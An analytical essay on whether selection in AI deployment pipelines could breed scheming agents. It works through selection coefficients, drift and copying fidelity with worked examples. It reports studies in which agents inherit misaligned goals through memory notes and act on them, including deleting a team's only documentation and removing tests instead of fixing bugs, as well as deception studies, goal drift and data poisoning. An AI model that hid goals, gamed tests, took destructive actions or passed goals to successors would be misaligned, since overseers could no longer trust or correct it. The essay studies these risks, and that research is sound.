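# Estimating selection coefficients and effective population sizes in real AI deployment pipelines

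## The claim and the quantities that test it

Population genetics is the study of how the frequencies of inherited variants change over time. Two quantities determine whether natural selection or chance decides if a variant spreads or disappears. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage of one variant over another in copies left per generation, so s = 0.05 means 5% more copies. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an idealised population whose variant frequencies would fluctuate randomly as much as those of the real one.

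Some AI safety researchers think that a comparable process may act on AI systems after their release. A company that deploys an AI system keeps only some of its output. Engineers review its code, test suites reject changes that break something, and users rate its responses with a thumbs up or down. Output that passes tends to stay in use, and people or other AI systems copy it. If the copies vary, and the variants that pass most often are not the ones the company would want, selection could in principle change a system that was harmless at release. Whether this happens in practice depends on quantities for which nobody appears to have published an end-to-end estimate from a live commercial pipeline. The available figures are partial measurements, calculations from those measurements, and values assumed for illustration.

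### Scheming, and the strongest form of the claim

Scheming means that an AI system pursues a goal its developers do not want and hides this to keep or gain influence. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to get its change accepted does something its developers dislike, but it is not scheming if it does so openly or only to finish the task. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use the word in much the same sense in *The Selfish Machine?*, for AI systems that act docile while concealing selfish intentions.

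The claim starts with a company deploying an AI system that has no hidden goals. Its behaviour still varies between running copies because their instructions, memories and tasks differ, and nobody designs this variation. Filters (any steps that keep some variants and discard others) retain the variants that do well on whatever the filters respond to. A variant that only looks good to reviewers has an advantage over one that does all the work needed to be good. People copy the survivors, the copies vary in turn, and over many rounds the small advantages add up to an agent that strategically deceives its overseers, without anyone having to intend this at any step.

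*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, argues that selection favours variants that look safe under evaluation but act unsafely in deployment. In its account, openly unsafe variants fail evaluation, while genuinely safe ones pass but bear the full fitness penalty of being safe. Variants that only look safe avoid both penalties, so they have the highest fitness, and each generation widens the gap between tested and actual behaviour. The survey treats this as an observed phenomenon, based on Anthropic's finding that reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) can generalise into broader misalignment. But that finding concerns how a model generalises and doesn't show that some variants leave more copies than others, which the fitness ranking requires.

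### Who argues for it, and what kind of process they mean

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the general argument that natural selection will act on AI. He argues that AI systems meet three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. He treats any similarity between one version and the next as enough to meet the second condition. He also argues that selection can favor deception. Most AIs in a large population may at first be unable to hide dangerous tendencies, but people are less likely to shut down the few that can, so the ability becomes more common. He compares these AIs to Volkswagen cars that polluted less during emissions tests than on the road.

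In an appendix, Hendrycks concedes that a sceptic could accept that selection occurs but argue that it is weak. He thinks the sceptic would then have to show that adaptation is slow, that there are few different agents, and that there is little competition. This is useful because each condition could be measured. His own figure for speed, that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, is speculation about future systems.

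Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, and breeders have used it to make dogs meek. As long as people decide which AI systems to build and release, they can select against deceit. For deception to emerge in a properly Darwinian way, it would have to grow slightly with each generation without ever provoking developers to select against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. They also suspect that the argument is circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it must already be selfish. Their examples are whole models, such as GPT-4 and its successors. The reply has less force for memory entries and instruction files, which people copy with much less scrutiny than companies give a new model.

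Two posts from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, deal with those smaller objects. The first, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), looks at agents with long-term memory. In its main example, an AI occasionally dislikes how the company handles the welfare of AI systems and writes a note saying so in a memory bank that humans cannot read. Later instances read the note and become a little more likely to share the concern, until it is strong enough to motivate taking power. The post mentions "cumulative selection pressures" on memories as a reason audits before release could miss the problem. It calls the risk speculative and reports no clear concrete case.

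The second post, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), goes further and calls spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment. It still considers this quite unlikely for the AI systems of the time, which were poor at stealth and long-term planning. It cites as a precedent the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on Twitter/X. That case shows a stray trait spreading after release, but the trait was very conspicuous, so the case is weak evidence that hidden traits would spread.

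Both posts rely partly on agents that spread a goal on purpose, because a long-term goal gives its holder a reason to recruit later instances. An agent that tampers with other agents' memory files already has a goal and a plan that selection did not produce, so the variation it introduces is directed. The 2026 post also describes an unintentional route, in which agents pick up a misaligned tendency from a shared codebase and continue it without planning to. Population genetics applies much more directly to that route.

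The theoretical literature makes the same separation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed and selection only makes existing behaviours more or less common. In agent-directed evolution, agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. The Darwinian process can take arbitrarily long if the favoured behaviour starts out rare. Agent-directed search is faster when learning works well, but if its evaluation target is wrong, more search leads to the wrong behaviour sooner. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) likewise replaces random mutation with a tree of designs in which each AI designs its successors. In this model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success on top of genuine capability, evolution selects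 for both. That result depends on deception having a positive s, which is one of the things that need measuring.

A simulation shows how easily the two processes can be confused. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed and revised their strategies between rounds. When the rules allowed deception, the win rate of an agent running on the Qwen model rose from 0.12 to 0.56, and it deceived more often and more intensely. When the rules didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48 and its deception score rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Deception was therefore already common before any evolution took place. *Evolving Deception* attributes the increase to agents that blame their losses on unconvincing lies and write better ones. This is directed revision by a capable model in a contest, so it is weak evidence about small random changes passing through code review.

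### A coding agent and its instruction file

An invented example, with assumed numbers, illustrates the vocabulary. A software company runs the same coding agent in 100 projects. Each project has an instruction file, a page of text that the agent reads at the start of every session. The file explains how to run the tests, which style to follow, and what not to change. Both the developers and the agent edit it. Every quarter, each team replaces its file with a copy of some project's current version, either its own or another's, so there are always 100 files.

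A new line appears in one of the files: "If a test fails for a reason unrelated to the change, skip it." Files with this line and files without it are two *variants*. The file is the *unit of inheritance*, which teams copy from one round to the next and which carries the trait. One quarterly round of copying is a *generation*. *Copying fidelity*, f, is the probability that a copy still carries its parent's trait. If one team in ten deletes the line while adapting the file, f is 0.9.

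Selection comes in because the agent's changes now get through review faster, and teams like to copy from projects that seem to run smoothly. If files with the line leave 10% more copies than files without it, s is 0.1. *Drift* comes in because teams also copy a file for reasons unrelated to its contents: it belonged to the project next door, or a developer brought it along from her last job. The line then spreads or vanishes by chance. (Writers on AI safety often use "drift" for something else, the wandering of an agent's goal during a long run, which is better called goal drift.)

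The skipped-test line is a shortcut, not scheming. The claim under test is that a long series of such lines, each kept because it helped, would end in scheming.

### The Price equation

The American theorist George Price found a general expression for how selection and imperfect copying change the average of a trait. In words: the change in the average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change in the trait between parent and copy, with each parent counted in proportion to the copies it leaves. In symbols:

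Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

Here z is the trait value of a parent, w the number of copies it leaves, w̄ the average of w, and z′ the average trait value among its copies. To derive the equation, Harris multiplies each type's frequency by w/w̄, which gives its frequency after selection. The next generation's average trait value is the average of z′ under these new frequencies. Subtracting the old average of z gives the total change, which splits into one part from reweighting the parents and another from z changing into z′. The first part is a covariance because the weights w/w̄ average to one.

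In the example, z is 1 for a file with the skipped-test line and 0 for a file without it. Suppose 10 of the 100 files have the line. Files with it leave 1.1 copies on average and the others leave 1.0, so w̄ is 1.01. The selection term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.01, or about 0.0089. With perfect copying, this would raise the line's share from 10% to 10.9%. If fidelity f is 0.95, the second term is −0.0054 and the share still rises, to about 10.3%. If f is 0.90, the second term is −0.0109 and the share falls to 9.8% despite the 10% advantage. A rare line that teams sometimes lose and never reinvent increases only if f(1 + s) > 1, so with a 10% advantage it needs a fidelity above about 0.91.

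Hendrycks's low bar for resemblance is a problem here, because any similarity is enough for the Price equation to apply, but not for a trait to spread, and still less for a series of traits to build on one another. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that if a company's spin-offs hardly resemble it after four generations, no more than about four generations of selection can accumulate, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost. By contrast, he puts the error rate of DNA at about one per hundred million bases per generation. He also stresses that the equation contains a covariance, not a correlation, so a trait that predicts copying perfectly can still barely spread if the differences in copying are tiny.

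### When selection outweighs drift

The Price equation, used this way, gives the expected change. In a population of 100 files the actual change scatters widely around it, and a new line, present in a single file, will most likely disappear within a few rounds even if it helps. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a variant eventually takes over the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. For a haploid population, where each individual carries one copy of the trait as a file does, and for a variant that starts as a single copy with perfect fidelity, the formula with N_e = N is

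u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/N, so a variant with no effect on copying is as likely as any other file to become the ancestor of all later files. The values below come from the formula with N = 100.

| s | N × s | Probability of fixation, u | Relative to a neutral variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −1 | 0.003 | 0.3 times |
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 1.1 times |
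| 0.01 | 1 | 0.023 | 2.3 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.18 | 18 times |

A 10% advantage greatly improves a line's odds of survival, although the line still dies out about four times in five. A 0.1% advantage barely changes those odds.

The general rule comes from dividing u by the neutral value 1/N. When s is small, 1 − e^(−2s) is close to 2s, so the ratio is approximately 2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns)), which depends only on the product Ns. If Ns is far below 1, the ratio is roughly 1 + Ns, close to the neutral value of 1. If Ns is well above 1, the ratio approaches 2Ns and u approaches 2s, the rule of thumb Yudkowsky uses when he gives a 3% advantage a 6% chance of fixation.

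Comparing speeds gives the same threshold. Selection shifts a variant's frequency p by about s × p(1 − p) per generation, always in the same direction. Drift adds a random step of typical size √(p(1 − p)/N_e). Steady shifts accumulate in proportion to time, and random steps only in proportion to its square root, so selection outweighs drift if given enough time. But drift alone tends to eliminate or fix a variant within something like N_e generations, which limits the time available. At p = 1/2, the accumulated shift over N_e generations exceeds the accumulated scatter once N_e|s| passes 2. Selection therefore outweighs drift only when N_e|s| is well above 1. The rule uses the absolute value of s because it also applies to harmful variants. When N_e|s| is below 1, a line that slightly hurts its file can spread by luck almost as easily as one that slightly helps.

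N_e can be far smaller than the head count, N. When the two differ, the formula becomes u = (1 − e^(−2N_e·s/N)) / (1 − e^(−2N_e·s)). With 1,000 projects and s = 0.05, a new line has a 9.5% chance of fixation if N_e is also 1,000. If nearly everyone copies from a few popular templates and N_e is 10, the chance drops to about 0.16%, not much higher than the 0.1% chance for a neutral line.

The formula gives the chance that a variant reaches fixation from a single appearance, but an AI agent may write the same line repeatedly in different projects. With ten independent appearances at s = 0.1 and N = 100, the chance that at least one reaches fixation is 86%, if each has its own separate trial. Fixation is also a demanding standard for a safety question, since a dangerous variant can do harm while it is in only one project out of a hundred.

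### Six conditions as a list of measurements

Yudkowsky argues that competition for limited resources among things that pass on their characteristics is not enough to produce evolution. Incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the survivors are more competent than average, but he calls this winnowing, the same kind of process that makes long-lived stars more common in the night sky. New stars don't inherit the features of long-lived ones. He lists six conditions for selection to accumulate and produce complex adaptations, and says all six must hold through many iterations.

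Each condition corresponds to something one can try to measure in a deployment pipeline, but doing so requires two more quantities. The retention rate, r, is the fraction of items that pass a filter. The filter sharpness, b, is how steeply an item's chance of passing rises with the trait the filter responds to. A review that rejects half of all items at random has an r of 0.5 and a b of zero, so it doesn't select for any trait.

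| Condition | Quantity | What to count for the instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Entities that replicate | Unit of inheritance | Which text actually passes between projects |
| Substantial variation in characteristics | Number of independent variants, N_e | How many files differ, and how many descend from one template |
| Substantial variation in reproduction | Retention rate r; spread in copies left | How many copies each file leaves per round |
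| Lasting correlation between the two | Selection coefficient s; filter sharpness b | Whether files with the line leave more copies, this quarter and the next |
| High-fidelity, long-range heritability | Copying fidelity f | Share of copies that still have the line after one, four and ten rounds |
| Frequent births in a large part of the population | Generation time and turnover | Share of files that teams replace each quarter |
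| All of this through many iterations | Number of generations before a reset | Rounds of copying before someone rewrites the file from scratch |

The last row strongly affects how long a variant takes to spread in calendar time. Yudkowsky gives 768 generations for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread, which matches the approximation 2 ln(N)/s for a population of 100,000. For the 100 instruction files and s = 0.1, the same approximation gives about 92 generations, which is 23 years if the files are copied quarterly but three months if agents copy them every night.

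A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expects selection on text memories during deployment to be milder than reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good outputs. The commenter argues that a filter that judges memories by their effect on a six-month project, or by whether they escape a review six months later, can select for patience and concealment but leaves time for very few rounds of mutation and selection. The post's author replies that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning during deployment, would bring much of the selection back.

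Yudkowsky's list is a test for complex adaptations, and a reader of his essay objected that simple changes can be dangerous too. If self-replicating machines have a circuit that stops them from copying, one mutation that breaks the circuit, followed by a single step of selection, is enough to make them dangerous. Something similar could happen to the instruction file if a team deletes the line telling the agent to ask before it touches the live system, work goes faster, and other teams copy the shorter file. Scheming looks more complex, since the agent has to keep track of what its overseers can see and act differently when they are not looking. But if the underlying model can already do this, a variant might only need to switch the behaviour on, which would take far fewer generations than building it through selection.

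## What is inherited, how faithfully and how often

Selection can only build on a trait if something carries it from one round to the next. Several parts of a deployed AI system could do this, from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a single note in a memory bank. They differ in who copies them and in which records show the copying, so an estimate of the selection coefficient s for one doesn't apply to the others.

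| Unit of inheritance | Who copies it | What counts as one generation | Log that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | A successor, built from the old model, takes over its work | Model registry with parent checkpoints, training-data records |
| Instruction file or system prompt | Developers and agents | Someone starts a new file from an older one | Version-control history |
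| Memory entry | The agent | An agent reads an entry and writes a new one that carries it on | Memory reads and writes, with session numbers |
| Shared skill | Users and agents | Someone installs or adapts a copy elsewhere | Install and fork records |
| Other text and code | Data collectors, search tools, agents | A later model or agent reads it and shows the trait | Training-corpus index, retrieval logs, transcripts |

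### Weights and their successors

Loading the same weights onto a thousand servers makes a thousand perfect copies, but they don't vary, so there is nothing to select. The weights also stay the same during use, because today's large models learn nothing from their conversations, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. The company separately collects feedback, then trains, evaluates and releases a new version. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is only looking up text. A generation of weights therefore passes when a successor is released, however many conversations take place in between.

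*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) works out when such successors form a Darwinian population. It treats whole trained models as the organisms, and the gradual change of weights within one training run as development, like an animal's growth. Models reproduce through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), distillation (training a model on another's outputs) or the training of a next generation. The population is Darwinian if it meets Lewontin's three conditions, but the paper sets a higher bar for inheritance than Hendrycks does, requiring descendants to inherit substantial structure from their parents.

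The usual equations of population genetics need stronger assumptions. They hold only if developers choose parent models in proportion to performance, a model's performance does not depend on which other models are around, and the tasks stay roughly the same. In an experiment with populations of very small language models, selection lowered the average error weakly but persistently, with about as much random scatter as theory predicts. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible in this experiment than in commercial markets, where engineers may change the objective between versions.

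Dalla Riva also separates what a model learns from what keeps its lineage going. Training rewards predicting the next word, while benchmarks, deployment and user preferences determine which models get successors, and this selection acts on the model as a whole. A small hidden habit would pass to the next version along with everything else, but it would probably have little influence on whether there is a next version.

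### Instruction files, memories and skills

Text is much easier to copy than a model, but its copies are also easier to miscount. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on models that keep learning after release, gives an early example of agents learning through shared memory, in which several subagents of the coding tool Claude Code share one instruction file, CLAUDE.md. There is still only one copy of the file, however many subagents read it. A variant in the file affects behaviour when agents read it, but it reproduces only when someone makes another file from it.

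Memory entries differ in that agents write most of them, often without review. A note can lead a later session to do something the earlier session didn't do. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared fresh sessions with and without memories from harmless interactions. Memories of users who had wanted emotional support raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poems from 21% to 55%. Supporting an upset user was reasonable, and the bias arose when a later session applied the lesson to judging poetry. This looks more like a mutation during copying than faithful inheritance, so the result is better evidence about the supply of variants than about f.

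A skill is a packaged procedure, usually a text file with some scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. It works much like an instruction file, except that people publish skills to share them. When a registry records which skill was copied from which, it provides a family tree, which other units mostly lack.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours learning that agents store as text, because people can read, filter and delete it, whereas they can't simply remove what a model has learned through changes to its weights. But it acknowledges that if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent can copy itself by copying those files, without access to any weights.

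### Why merged code is not offspring

A pull request is a proposed code change that becomes part of the main codebase when a reviewer merges it. Merging it does not create another copy of the agent that wrote it, so a merged pull request should not be counted as that agent's descendant. Suppose reviewers merge 90% of what variant A proposes and 60% of what variant B proposes, but the company goes on starting as many sessions of each variant as before. A's code is retained at a higher rate, but the selection coefficient s between the two variants is still zero.

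The merged code counts as reproduction only if it makes later agents more like A. This could happen if the code enters a successor's training data, if a search tool retrieves it into another agent's context, or if an agent working in the same repository imitates it. If the company gives A more work because of its merge rate, that is also reproduction, but of A's configuration. To test for imitation, researchers can give agents the same tasks in two versions of the repository, only one of which contains A's code, and compare how often the trait appears in each.

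Only what the code shows can return this way. A later agent can copy a skipped test but not the reason for skipping it, unless a comment gives the reason or the agent guesses it. Scheming depends heavily on the reasons behind actions, so I would be surprised by a high f for scheming through code alone, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Measuring fidelity

A copy can show a trait that it did not inherit from its parent. If the base model skips failing tests in 25% of projects, finding the habit in 30% of the copies of a test-skipping agent's setup is weak evidence that they inherited it. Biologists deal with this problem by using parent-offspring regression, in which they plot the trait in each offspring against the trait in its parent and measure the slope, h. For a yes-or-no trait, the slope is f − μ, where f is the rate at which the trait appears in copies of parents that had it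 and μ is the rate in copies of parents that lacked it. Here h is 0.30 − 0.25, or 0.05.

The slope matters because it is the part of selection that survives copying. If offspring average a + hz for a parent with trait value z, the Price equation becomes

Δz̄ = (a + hz̄ − z̄) + h × Cov(w/w̄, z)

The bracketed term is the change that would happen without selection. Selection adds the covariance multiplied by h, so with a slope of 0.05, only a twentieth of the selection in one round reaches the next.

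The regression requires a record of which copy came from which parent. Its estimate is also biased if parent and offspring share other influences, such as a difficult codebase that leads every agent to take shortcuts. Assigning memories or files to new sessions at random removes this bias.

The other method is to follow a trait over several rounds without selection. If descendants that lack the trait never gain it, the share that still have it after k rounds is f^k. With f = 0.9 this is 35% after ten rounds, and with f = 0.99 it is 90%. If they can gain it, the difference in this share between descendants of carriers and descendants of non-carriers shrinks as (f − μ)^k. Both formulas assume that fidelity is the same in every lineage, but it differed between lineages in the experiments on agent memory.

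### Do agents continue what a predecessor began?

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested one handover through memory. They gave the first agent a system prompt that made it misaligned and put it in a situation where it could not act on its goal. A second agent, with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, then inherited the first agent's memory and had the opportunity to act on that goal. The 20 scenarios included deleting a team's only copy of its documentation and removing a test instead of fixing the bug.

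Across ten models, the second agent carried out the first agent's goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated it. When the prompt described only what the first agent valued, the rate was 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In control runs without the misaligned prompt, no agent pursued the goal. μ is therefore close to zero, so these rates can serve as rough estimates of f for one handover.

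These estimates are probably high, because an automated search had picked the prompts that best produced the behaviour. Das and colleagues claim only that such inheritance can happen, not that it is common. The experimenters also introduced the misalignment, so the results describe transmission once a misaligned agent exists. The instructions that a first agent leaves for its successors are also more directed than a random variant would be.

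Fidelity depended on both the content and the channel. When the goal was stated, agents transmitted plainly harmful goals in 48% of runs and goals that were undesirable only in context in 68%. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, the first agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, but the second agent acted on it in only 11% of runs, mostly because it didn't find and open the file.

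The same experiments included a longer test, with up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight of the ten model-scenario pairs, the sessions added a lot of new notes. In five of those eight, the successor still acted on the old goal at close to the maximum rate after 100 sessions, which would imply a survival rate of about 0.995 per session. But the three failures were the three most harmful scenarios, so an average f would be too low for the mild goals and too high for the harmful ones. In one of the failures, the first intervening session flagged the instruction as suspect. In another, the eleventh session added a warning, and in the third, the note gradually lost its effect among 59 kilobytes of other notes.

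Another problem with reading this as f^100 is that the intervening sessions did not have to copy the note a hundred times. They could add entries but not delete any, so the original note stayed in the store throughout. The experiment therefore measured how long one parent survives and keeps its influence. A memory system that regularly rewrites and condenses its notes would be a much harder test.

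Replacing the model didn't reliably stop goals from being inherited. In half of the tested pairs, a goal was at least as effective with a different successor model as with the model that wrote it. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in two of eight runs, and on notes from the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash in all eight. A company can therefore replace a model while goals in the old model's notes continue to affect its successor.

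Agents can also inherit behaviour from a transcript. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated stock-trading task, where an agent had to maximise profit despite pressure to favour low emissions. The newer models tested, all from 2025, showed essentially no goal drift on their own over 30 steps. When they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

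Some of this inheritance was in the portfolio rather than in the agent's aims. In the harder version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but failed to sell the stocks they had taken over, so their drift score, which counted all holdings, stayed high. The takeover test under pressure used a single drifted run as the parent, so it shows that inheritance is possible, but its data cannot support a regression. When Menon and colleagues repeated the work in a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect depended strongly on the setting.

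A related test kept the same model but changed its system prompt halfway through a run. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Replacing an instruction file but leaving the transcript in place may not end the lineage.

### The condition for a rare trait to persist

Suppose a fraction p of the population carries a trait with advantage s and copying fidelity f. If the trait doesn't arise afresh, its share in the next generation is

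p′ = f(1 + s)p / (1 + sp)

While the trait is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the share changes by a factor of f(1 + s) each generation. The share therefore grows only if f(1 + s) > 1, the condition used in the instruction-file example, or equivalently if s > 1/f − 1.

| Fidelity f | Where the value comes from | s needed to persist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Assumed | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | Assumed | 0.11 |
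| 0.8 | Assumed | 0.25 |
| 0.58 | Measured by Das and colleagues, goal stated | 0.72 |
| 0.18 | Measured by Das and colleagues, values only | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | Assumed, 90% of sessions restart | 9 |

The last row covers a common arrangement in which 90% of sessions start from the original model with nothing carried over. Even if the rest copy a trait perfectly, f is only 0.1, so carriers need to leave more than ten times as many copies as others for the trait to spread. These restarts correspond to immigration in population genetics, a steady inflow of the original type. They don't help against a trait that the original model already has, and a session that loads the shared memory bank isn't a restart for anything in that bank.

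A trait that meets the condition spreads until its share p satisfies f(1 + s) = 1 + sp, so with f = 0.8 and s = 0.5 it stops at 40%, short of fixation. A trait that fails the condition can still persist if agents keep reinventing it. With f = 0.8, s = 0.1 and the trait arising anew in one copy per thousand, it stays at about 0.8% of the population. That may be enough to cause harm, but so few copies carry the trait that later variants have little chance to build on it.

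Complex traits are harder to maintain. If a behaviour depends on 20 separate instructions and each survives copying with probability 0.98, the whole set survives with probability 0.67, and s must exceed 0.5 just to maintain it. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* similarly argues that most selection on genomes goes into maintaining what is already there against copying errors. The essay also derived a numerical limit on the information in a genome, but Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that computer simulations did not support it. The calculation for the 20 instructions doesn't depend on that limit, but it does assume that the text has to hold the whole behaviour, rather than one sentence that switches on something the model can already do.

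### Retraining on a parent's output

When developers train a model on text from an earlier model, the copying step is a random sample. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) represents a model's knowledge as a list of facts, capabilities and ways of behaving, each with a probability. A child model's probabilities are the frequencies of these items in n samples drawn from its parent. This is the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of drift, in which each generation is a random draw from the one before. The individuals in this process are training samples, so n is the number of samples one learner sees, not the number of deployed models.

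Diversity, H, is the probability that two random draws from the model give different items. Sampling alone shrinks it by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation, and an item that misses one sample is gone for good. Gilestro then adds m samples of verified real data to each generation. They act as immigrants from a source that never changes, and diversity settles at

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

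where H* is the diversity of the real data. If m is much smaller than n, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), and n has dropped out. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether the inherited sample has two hundred items or two million. The reason is that a larger sample weakens two things equally. Drift removes about H/n per generation, and the real samples restore about 2m(H* − H)/n. Setting these equal cancels n. Conservation biologists have a rule of the same form, one migrant per generation.

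A pipeline can keep its overall diversity and still lose a particular rare item. An item with frequency p appears at least once in m real samples with probability 1 − e^(−mp), so a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand examples needs about ten thousand real examples per generation for a 63% chance of appearing. Real data also protect only the topics they cover. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the data over all ten preserved 7%.

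Gilestro connects this with an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training the larger models on twenty times as much data didn't protect them. If that also holds for ordinary text, a few hundred documents could pass a behaviour from deployed agents to a successor, even if those documents make up a negligible share of the corpus.

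The count rule applies to drift, but how well real data hold back a favoured variant depends on their share of the samples. Suppose the real data don't contain the variant. Each round of real data then dilutes it to a fraction n/(n + m) of its share, so this fraction acts as f, and the variant persists if s is greater than m/n. With ten real samples, s must exceed 0.05 if there are 200 inherited samples, but only 0.000005 if there are two million. The ten real samples protect diversity from drift equally well in both cases, but in the second they offer practically no resistance to selection.

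Neural networks copy less exactly than this model assumes. In Gilestro's tests, two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. When trained only on its own images of digits, it went from thirty distinguishable kinds to one within fifteen generations. Training on a mix with about 10% real data preserved all thirty kinds, whereas under the exact-copying model 5% would have been enough.

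Gilestro also ran three lineages of a small language model through six generations. Each child started from its parent's adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed base model), learned one new skill from 300 examples, and rehearsed older skills on another 150. Lineages that never merged inherited skills very faithfully, and accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. When lineages had to average their weights with another lineage's every generation, overall accuracy fell to 0.27, compared with 0.80 without merging.

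In a further run, Gilestro added selection by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. Average performance rose sooner but ended at about the same level, 0.804 compared with 0.796 for lineages that never merged. This is a weak test of selection, because every lineage was going to learn every skill anyway.

Other experiments tested what makes two models incompatible. Models trained for a long time on different tasks still merged well, while models that had learned opposite ways of answering the same questions did not. Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance in a model population is a convention, a way of answering a class of questions, more than a set of weights. This suggests tracing behaviour through a family tree by asking parent and child models the same questions, because comparing their weights may not show whether a convention was inherited.

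### How long a generation takes

Yudkowsky's list of conditions includes frequent births in a large part of the population. A generation's length in calendar time is the length of a period divided by the fraction of the population newly made in it. If teams replace 5 of 100 instruction files with fresh copies each week, a generation takes 20 weeks, even if agents read the files thousands of times a day. If a memory bank gains ten entries a day and loses none, its generation lengthens from 10 days at 100 entries to 100 days at 1,000. New entries count as births only if they derive from older ones.

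Calendar figures are scarce, because the experiments count rounds and not days.

| Unit and event | Interval or number of rounds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, next release | Months, in an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Illustration |
| Weights that learn in deployment, next update | One day, in a protocol that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* imagines | Proposal |
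| Adapter, next retraining | Six rounds in Gilestro's experiment | Measured in rounds |
| Memory bank, next session | Up to 100 sessions in the tests by Das and colleagues | Measured in sessions, without forced recopying |
| Transcript, next takeover | One takeover in the tests by Menon and colleagues | Measured in rounds |
| Instruction file, next copy | A quarter or a night, in the example of the 100 projects | Assumed |

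When a company trains continually on users' clicks, the interval between updates can shrink to hours. To fill in the other rows for a real pipeline, its operator would need each unit's creation date and parent, which most version-control systems already record for files.

How quickly a trait spreads depends on both generation time and fidelity. With fidelity f = 0.8 and selective advantage s = 0.3, a rare trait grows by 4% per generation and doubles in about 18 generations. That takes under three weeks if agents recopy the unit every day, but about nine years if the unit is passed on only when a new model comes out every six months. With f = 0.75 and the same advantage, the trait shrinks, and faster copying makes it disappear sooner.

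## From retention rates to a selection coefficient

Whether a trait with a given fidelity persists depends on its selection coefficient, s. A company can estimate s by counting how often a filter keeps each variant and how many copies the survivors leave, or by tracking how common a variant is from one generation to the next.

### Two variants and one filter

If a filter keeps a fraction r_A of variant A and r_B of variant B, and all survivors leave equally many copies, then

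s = r_A / r_B − 1

Suppose teams submit instruction files to a shared library, and a maintainer accepts 77% of files with the skipped-test line and 70% of files without it. Then s is 0.77/0.70 − 1, or 0.10. Acceptance rates of 14% and 7% also differ by seven percentage points, but they give an s of 1.

If each accepted file with the line leaves c_A copies and each accepted file without it leaves c_B, the formula becomes s = r_A c_A / (r_B c_B) − 1. Merge rates for code don't measure c_A or c_B, because merged code is not offspring.

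### Following a variant over time

A company can estimate s from a variant's share p in each round, even if it doesn't know what the filters rejected. If carriers leave 1 + s copies for every copy that non-carriers leave, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of 1 + s per generation, which here is one round. The slope of a line fitted to the log odds over time therefore estimates ln(1 + s). If a variant's share rises from 10% to 20% in eight rounds, the odds go from 0.111 to 0.25, the slope is ln(2.25)/8 = 0.101, and s is about 0.11.

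Copying errors also affect the slope. While a trait is rare and agents don't reinvent it, the slope estimates ln[f(1 + s)]. With copying fidelity f = 0.95 and s = 0.10, the slope is 0.044, and ignoring fidelity would give an estimate of only 0.045 for s. The slope is enough to determine whether a rare trait is spreading, but separating selection from copying losses requires an independent measurement of f.

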